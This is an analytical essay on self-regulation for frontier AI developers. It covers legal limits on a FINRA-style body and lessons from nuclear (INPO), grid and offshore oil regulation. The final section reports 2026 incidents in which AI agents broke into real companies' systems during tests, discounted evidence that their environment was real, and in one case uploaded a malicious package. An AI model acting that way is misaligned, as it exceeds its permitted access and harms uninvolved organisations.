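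The ruling formally concerns only the FTC. But dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now stand on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protections for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which an AI agency would lack.

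Thomas accepts that any AI supervisor would follow the party in power. He therefore relies on the body's private board to keep it independent. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The president could still apply pressure through the supervisor, which would approve the body's budget and could veto new board members.

Two legal writers think the board itself would be unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint senior federal officials with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint junior ones. Zac Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA is unlawful because it examines firms, writes rules and enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers, and that an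 AI regulator modelled on it would be unlawful too. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise and limited government and made the same argument about FINRA in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, a Cato blog post, agrees that directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers.

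Courts haven't adopted this view of FINRA, which has operated for years without such appointments. But *Slaughter* strengthens the argument, because the Court treated writing binding rules for private parties and judging cases against them as executive work, and FINRA does both. If the Court decided that a private board doing this work exercises executive power, the president would have to be able to control its members, and the board would lose the independence that Thomas wants it to have.

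The PCAOB, which regulates auditors, shows what might happen when the government appoints a regulator's board. Congress called the PCAOB a private corporation but had the SEC appoint its board, and the SEC has now removed four of the five members. The government doesn't appoint FINRA's governors, so it can't replace them in the same way, but this independence is also why Morgan objects to FINRA.

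Thomas's design could carry less legal risk if the board's rules took effect only after the supervisor approved them, and its heavier penalties only after the supervisor reviewed them, because the board would then look more like an adviser. Thomas also suggests that Congress might name the initial independent governors in the statute, but Congress can't appoint federal officers itself, so that could be the easiest part to challenge.

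The Congressional Research Service describes ways to restrain a politically controlled agency without protecting its members' jobs. Congress could require a supermajority vote, so that a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other party could not act without a vote from the other party. It could also require a quorum. If the quorum were four and the president dismissed the two members from the other party, the commission could not act until the Senate confirmed replacements.

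For AI, these devices would work best if they applied only to decisions that weakened a safety rule. If they applied to every decision, a deadlocked supervisor could not approve new rules or suspend a dangerous model.

### When competitors agree on release rules

Antitrust law is the remaining constraint, and it most restricts bodies with little government backing. The leading case on professionals who regulate their competitors involved North Carolina's dental board. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. After dentists complained that kiosks and salons were whitening teeth at lower prices, the board sent at least 47 letters telling such providers and their suppliers to stop, and many did.

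The FTC said this broke antitrust law, and the board replied that it was part of the state. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has the state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, be able to veto or change them, and not compete in the market itself. It isn't enough that the supervisor could step in.

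The dental ruling requires stricter supervision than the phone-fund case does. A supervisor that approves everything without reading it may satisfy the Constitution but wouldn't protect a dentists' board from an antitrust suit. The dental ruling would apply directly if a state such as California let developers run an AI licensing board. Congress could set different requirements for a federal body, though borrowing the ruling's would be sensible.

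An older case applies the same idea to federal self-regulators. The New York Stock Exchange made its members cut their private phone lines to two Texas brokerages and refused to say why. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that the exchange could be liable under antitrust law, because no government agency had the power to review the exchange's decision and the exchange had given the brokerages no notice or hearing.

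A purely private AI body would have no antitrust immunity, so the legality of its rules would depend on what its members agreed to. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, Herbert Hovenkamp (2026), a leading antitrust scholar, distinguishes an agreement to hold back innovation from a product standard. He thinks a bare agreement to restrain AI development is unlikely to work. Courts have generally rejected such agreements, though he allows that a sufficiently powerful threat might change their view. He also doesn't trust profit-seeking competitors to choose the right amount of innovation, because they would choose the most profitable amount, which would almost certainly be much less.

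Courts are much more likely to uphold genuine standards. About 600 private bodies set standards in the United States, and judges usually weigh a standard's benefits against any harm to competition. In the leading case that Hovenkamp cites, a court upheld a foundation's standards for commercial refrigerators. The court required a manufacturer whose design failed to show either discrimination or a scheme that was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable. By this reasoning, developers could probably agree to test whether their models help with biological weapons and refuse to release any model that failed. An agreement to release nothing for six months, whatever the tests found, would be much harder to defend.

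Hovenkamp's examples also show how competitors can misuse a standard. In 1980 a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the proposal failed by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court later refused to shield one of the steel companies from antitrust liability. In an AI body with a dozen members, a few developers of closed models could agree on a test that open models always failed, without having to recruit hundreds of voters. Publishing test results and giving outsiders a majority would make such an agreement harder to hide.

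Some lawyers think present antitrust rules discourage useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) writes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but labs may avoid them for fear of an antitrust investigation. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress create safe harbours for safety work or copy an existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Legal uncertainty could deter even lawful agreements, because a company that loses a private antitrust suit pays three times the damage.

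In 2026 senators sought to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It had become more important by September, because developers were openly discussing slowing down together. According to another Lawfare article, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In most industries, antitrust officials would soon contact a market leader that offered to stop making its main product if its competitors did too.

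Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call AI developers' request for an exemption "a ruse". According to Hovenkamp, former FTC chair Lina Khan believes that existing law, the courts and the FTC can deal with dangerous AI products. He replies that these remedies come only after the harm, and that if they were good enough, the country wouldn't have so many bodies setting safety standards in advance.

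If courts already approve most honest safety standards, as Hovenkamp's analysis suggests, developers need an antitrust exemption mainly for agreements that courts would reject, such as a general delay of new models. Hovenkamp doesn't draw this conclusion himself, but it gives critics a better argument than suspicion. Such a delay might be wise if a new model were dangerous enough. But it would also let the leading companies charge more for their existing models without being overtaken, so a public official should have to approve it. An exemption could safely cover shared tests and warnings about dangerous flaws. It should exclude agreements on prices and customers, and expire unless Congress renews it.

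Thomas's proposed voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act would also exempt developers from antitrust liability, but officials would have to oversee the meetings.

### What closer control costs

More public control makes an AI body easier to defend in court and harder for its members to capture, but it also removes some of the speed and independence that were the reasons for having a private body. As the Cato essay puts it, "the constitutional cure threatens the underlying justification for this regulatory approach."

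Supervision could cause long delays. If the SEC opens proceedings on a disputed FINRA rule, it can take up to 240 days after publication to decide. Hassabis wants the body he proposes to update its tests perhaps every quarter. On that timetable, two more updates could fall due before the supervisor had approved the first. A statute could have the supervisor approve a test's purpose and general method in advance, and let staff change the questions without further approval. The supervisor would control the choices that matter most to the public, and staff could respond quickly when developers learned to pass an old test.

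Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, makes the case for delegation in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He thinks government has too little expertise, moves too slowly and can't easily support the research that good testing needs. He adds that other countries may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one the US government runs alone. But he calls the case for delegation incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers. His point about other countries also gets weaker as presidential control grows, because a foreign government that distrusts the White House may distrust a test that the White House can rewrite.

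Cato proposes splitting the FINRA model into several private evaluation bodies. Congress would charter them, and each would be overseen by an agency that already knows the subject. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency might oversee a body for cyberattacks, and the health department one for biological risks. The table compares this plan with Thomas's.

| Decision | Thomas | Cato Institute |
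|---|---|---|
| Which models the rules cover | The supervisor | CAISI |
| Writing and updating tests | One SRO, with the supervisor's approval | Several specialised private bodies, above a federal minimum |
| Routine audits | The SRO's examiners | Private bodies, which could also audit one another |
| Correcting smaller problems | The SRO | A mixed public-private body could recommend fixes |
| Suspending a model or imposing heavy penalties | Mostly the supervisor, with appeal to a court | A federal agency, or a private body subject to prompt agency review |

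The two plans are more alike than Cato's criticism of an AI FINRA suggests, since both leave the heaviest penalties largely to government. Cato's is safer from constitutional challenge because its private bodies would have less coercive power. Its specialists might also catch a biological risk that a general examiner missed. But a developer would have to deal with several bodies, and a model that was dangerous in an unfamiliar way might not be covered by any of them.

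Cato also wants evaluators to compete, which could improve their methods. But if developers could choose among them, the most lenient evaluator would attract the most business, as happened with Gujarat's pollution auditors. Cato recognises that competition could weaken standards and relies on the federal minimum to prevent this. Assigning evaluators to developers at random would protect standards better. Splitting up the body wouldn't solve the political problem either, because the president controls the health department as well as CAISI.

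### What SAFA would lack

As reported, SAFA would avoid most of these constitutional objections because it would have no government power to misuse. Its members would consent to its rules by contract. But nobody outside SAFA would approve those rules or punish it for ignoring a violation. A customer or rival who thought SAFA too lenient would have no agency to appeal to.

SAFA would also have no exemption from antitrust law. It could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. That would help with government lawsuits but wouldn't prevent private ones. A 2004 law also protects some standard-setting organisations from triple damages if they notify the government, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part. SAFA could therefore publish common tests with fairly little risk. The risk would be greater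 if it made Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to release their models, or punished one of them for releasing first.

One form of government enforcement would remain. If a developer advertised that it followed SAFA's standards and secretly broke them, the FTC could sue it for deceiving customers. But the FTC would first have to find out, and it would have no right to see SAFA's files unless it opened its own investigation. The president can also now dismiss the commissioners who would decide whether to sue.

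## Self-regulation among a few firms with catastrophic risks

SAFA's founders could point to one body that seems to work without a supervisor. Since 1979 the companies that run US nuclear reactors have inspected and graded one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). No government agency approves its standards, and its board consists of its own chief executive and those of its member companies. INPO resembles a frontier AI body more closely than FINRA does, because it has only 22 members and an accident at one can hurt them all. Brokers and doctors number in the hundreds of thousands, and one bad broker rarely ruins the rest.

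### How INPO grades a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the utilities founded INPO within the year. Its directors told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation", according to an NRC transcript.

INPO therefore sets standards that go beyond the law. It describes its methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. A full review has typically taken 18 to 25 people, some borrowed from other utilities. They watch the staff work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. The plant gets a score from 1 (best) to 5, and the inspectors explain the result to the utility's chief executive in person.

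Members must also report mishaps to INPO, and must report urgent ones within six business days of discovering them. If a mishap could happen elsewhere, INPO can issue recommendations that every member must follow.

INPO can suspend a member, but it relies mainly on embarrassment. In a closed session at an annual conference, chief executives see their companies ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. If an executive ignores INPO's advice, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. The scores are otherwise confidential, because INPO believes plant staff would speak less frankly if outsiders could read its reports.

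Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) described this system as a surprising success. The title refers to the executives' belief that a careless rival could destroy all their businesses. Rees also stressed that INPO's influence depended on the NRC, which could close a plant if private pressure failed.

Insurance also gives the companies a financial stake in one another's safety. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, receives INPO's evaluation reports, and the results affect what members pay. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires reactor owners to help pay for an accident at another company's plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. Each could owe more than $150 million per reactor. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly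 impossible to get insurance.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is often cited as INPO's great success. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter that the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low". The managers reacted defensively, so he sent another letter and then met the company's top two executives privately in April 1986. That June the NRC fined the company $200,000 over operators' errors.

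In October 1986 INPO inspected again and raised the score to 4. Around then, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its control-room crews more professional. The engineers reported the crews' conduct to management without result, then went to the NRC. The NRC learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours; the other was already off for refuelling.

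INPO pressed harder after the shutdown. It lowered the score to 5 again, and Pate insisted on seeing the company's interviews with staff, which the company had refused to share. In one, an employee described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. The company blamed its operators. Pate blamed head office, and in January 1988 he told a committee of the company's board that the crews' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for it. He supplied copies of his remarks for every director and asked the company to send one to the insurer and show one to the NRC's leaders.

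Austin assured the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine until then (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation*, 1989), and allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

INPO correctly identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown, which is good evidence for the value of expert peers. But the plant kept running for 15 months after its first rating of 5, and INPO improved the rating less than six months before the plant was closed. Whistleblowers exposed the sleeping crews, and a public agency, the NRC, stopped the reactor. INPO's letter probably helped force a change of leadership, which ten months of closure had not achieved. But by then the company couldn't reopen the plant without the NRC's permission,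 so it had a strong reason to take INPO seriously.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. GAO (2004) called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the water.

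NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* lists years of warnings:

- In 1990 plant staff proposed cutting openings that would make the lid easier to inspect and clean. The company cancelled the project, revived it in 1994 and then postponed it at least 11 times.
- From late 1998, acid clogged the filters on the plant's leak detectors. Staff had changed them monthly but now sometimes had to do so daily. In 1999 a laboratory found rust in the filters and suggested a small steam leak.
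- In 2000 workers left some of the acid on the lid. The company's auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the lid or at the videotapes of it.

Over the same period the company cut its engineering staff from 218 to 123.

INPO was inspecting the plant throughout. Its scores are secret, so the public can't check whether it had lowered Davis-Besse's score. The task force found that some outside reviewers had noticed the long history of leaks but had not put the signs together. The NRC, the public regulator, did no better and considered Davis-Besse a good performer. When the company resisted having the plant inspected by the end of 2001, the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million, according to the agency's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

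In 1994 the NRC compared its assessment of the plant with INPO's and judged them "essentially the same". Such agreement is reassuring only if the inspectors don't share a mistaken belief, and both the industry and the NRC thought that acid on a hot lid would dry into harmless crystals. Peer pressure couldn't help either, because chief executives can shame a colleague only over a problem that somebody has recognised. In 2003 INPO began sending teams to look for this kind of leak.

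### Did INPO make reactors safer?

US reactors have improved. In 1980 they generated less than 60% of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and since the early 2000s they have generated about 90%. INPO reports that radiation doses to workers and industrial accidents are near record lows. Emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, but only after two years of record lows.

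*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But other changes also contributed. The NRC rewrote its rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, and some of the worst plants closed. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found that reactors' operating performance also improved by about 10% after states deregulated electricity markets and a few large companies bought up many of the plants. Every operator belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

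Safety is also unusually profitable in nuclear power. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so a utility may save money by following INPO's advice. An AI developer that delays a model for extra tests loses sales.

Of the nine new companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. INPO has had little contact with some developers of very small reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The NRC also plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair considers the industry's safety culture very strong. But that culture developed when the NRC inspected more and all the companies belonged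 to INPO.

### The grid's voluntary rules

The electricity industry began with voluntary rules for the grid and later abandoned them. After a blackout in 1965, utilities founded the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write standards for keeping the power on. NERC couldn't punish anyone who ignored its standards, and by the late 1990s it was asking Congress for binding rules.

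On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the company had failed to trim. A software fault had silenced the control room's alarms, so operators didn't understand what was happening. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. FirstEnergy also owned Davis-Besse, which was still closed because of the hole in its reactor lid. US and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken NERC's voluntary rules, and their first recommendation was to make such rules compulsory.

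Congress did so in 2005. NERC became a supervised SRO under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and its standards became binding in June 2007. The law allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, a limit that has since risen with inflation. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. It withheld the company's name, but journalists identified it as Duke Energy, for which the penalty was less than four hours' revenue.

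NERC had binding powers but was still slow to write rules that would cost its members money. In February 2011 a cold spell shut down power plants in Texas, and NERC and FERC staff recommended better protection against freezing. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later many Texas plants froze again, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved compulsory winter standards that August. As Thomas points out, FERC can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject but can't impose consequences for an inadequate response. The delay is a good argument for his proposal to let an AI supervisor write the rule itself.

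### What the oil industry built

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The presidential commission that investigated it invited INPO officials to explain their system. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said any similar body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

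In its January 2011 report, the commission recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department and an industry-sponsored safety institute to develop and enforce standards (ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*). It warned that self-regulation had a "highly checkered history" and that the oil industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, according to Petroleum News. It also objected that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby, dominated the writing of safety standards. An API official replied that judging the whole industry by one incident did a "disservice" to people committed to safety (Facing South's *The challenge of reforming the oil industry's safety culture*, 2011).

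The industry created the Center for Offshore Safety that year and put it inside API, although the commission had wanted the institute to be separate from the industry's lobby. The centre accredits the auditors who check companies' safety management systems, and it shares lessons from accidents. But it publishes combined figures for its members instead of grading each one, so it puts less pressure on a weak company than INPO does. Its audits also have the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care checks.

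### How frontier AI compares

Ellis, a former chief executive of INPO, asked in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) why INPO worked and why nobody could replicate it. The table suggests some reasons.

| | Nuclear power | Electricity grid | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 | More than 1,000 companies bound by NERC's rules | Many operators and contractors | Perhaps a dozen |
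| Direct competition | Limited | Limited | Strong for drilling rights, weaker for customers | Intense |
| Can one firm's accident stop the others? | Yes | Yes, because failures spread along the wires | Yes, at least for months | Not so far |
| Agreed measures of safety | Shutdowns, radiation doses, INPO scores | Outages and detailed standards | Injuries, spills and audits | Few |
| Insurer's role in inspection | Receives INPO's reports | None comparable | None comparable | None comparable |
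| Public regulator | NRC can close a plant | FERC can fine companies and approves standards | Interior Department can halt drilling | Improvised powers, such as export controls |

AI is most like nuclear power in having few firms. A dozen chief executives could meet in one room and see a ranking of their safety work. The biggest difference is competition. Most utilities long had their own territories, so their engineers could share their best ideas without losing customers. INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage, and they still share it now that some of them compete. But Google and OpenAI sell to the same customers, and a description of how one of them fixed a dangerous model could also help the other build a better one.

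AI developers also lack a common measure like the number of emergency shutdowns, which means much the same at every reactor. One developer's model might pass its biological weapons test while a rival's model fails, only because the two companies wrote different tests. Chief executives would have little reason to feel ashamed of a low rank if they could blame the test. An AI body would need common tests before it could use INPO's methods.

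The secrecy of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations would be harder to justify in AI, which has no agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to step in if the inspectors fail. Only the notes from staff interviews would need to be kept secret.

The nuclear industry's insurance would be easier to copy. Suppose, using invented figures, that twelve developers each agreed to pay up to $1 billion if a rival's model caused a disaster that the rival couldn't pay for. If careless testing at one company raised the chance of such a disaster by two percentage points, each of the others would face an additional expected loss of up to $20 million. That is close to the $25 million each would pay towards a $300 million inspection budget, so they would have a financial reason to want that company inspected. Companies might still hide their mistakes, and Price-Anderson caps the nuclear industry's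 total liability, which weakens its reasons to prevent the worst accidents. Developers might need a law to make them join, as the nuclear companies did.

### Did the 2026 break-ins hurt anyone's rivals?

Nuclear executives know that the public will blame them for another company's accident. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan set back plans for new American reactors and sped up Germany's exit from nuclear power. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the US government stopped deepwater drilling for about five months, including by companies that had no part in it.

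Several incidents reported in the summer of 2026 could have shown whether AI developers share a fate. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its own models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

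No regulator halted the industry's testing or sales in response. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, when it made its disclosures, was about 47% higher than in the second, according to Nolan. Growth had been much faster the quarter before, and nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the incidents. But its business survived both its own failures and OpenAI's.

This is only a mild test of shared reputation. The break-ins did far less harm than a nuclear accident could, and so many leading developers had one that customers had few obviously safer companies to turn to. The incidents may also have hurt the industry less visibly, by strengthening the case for regulation. Still, executives watching that summer would have learned that a rival's model could break into another company without much harm to their own, whereas Three Mile Island taught nuclear executives that a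 rival's accident could hurt them badly.

The break-ins also suggest that the most useful part of INPO to copy first is its power to make every member check for a problem found at one of them. After OpenAI's disclosure, a body with that power could have told every developer to confirm within days that its test systems had no route to the internet. Some of the other break-ins may already have happened by then, but the order could have uncovered them sooner. Such an order reveals no trade secrets and delays no product for long. Somebody would still need to check that each developer had complied. The association for Davis-Besse's type of reactor gave its members advice about leaks but never checked whether they had followed it.
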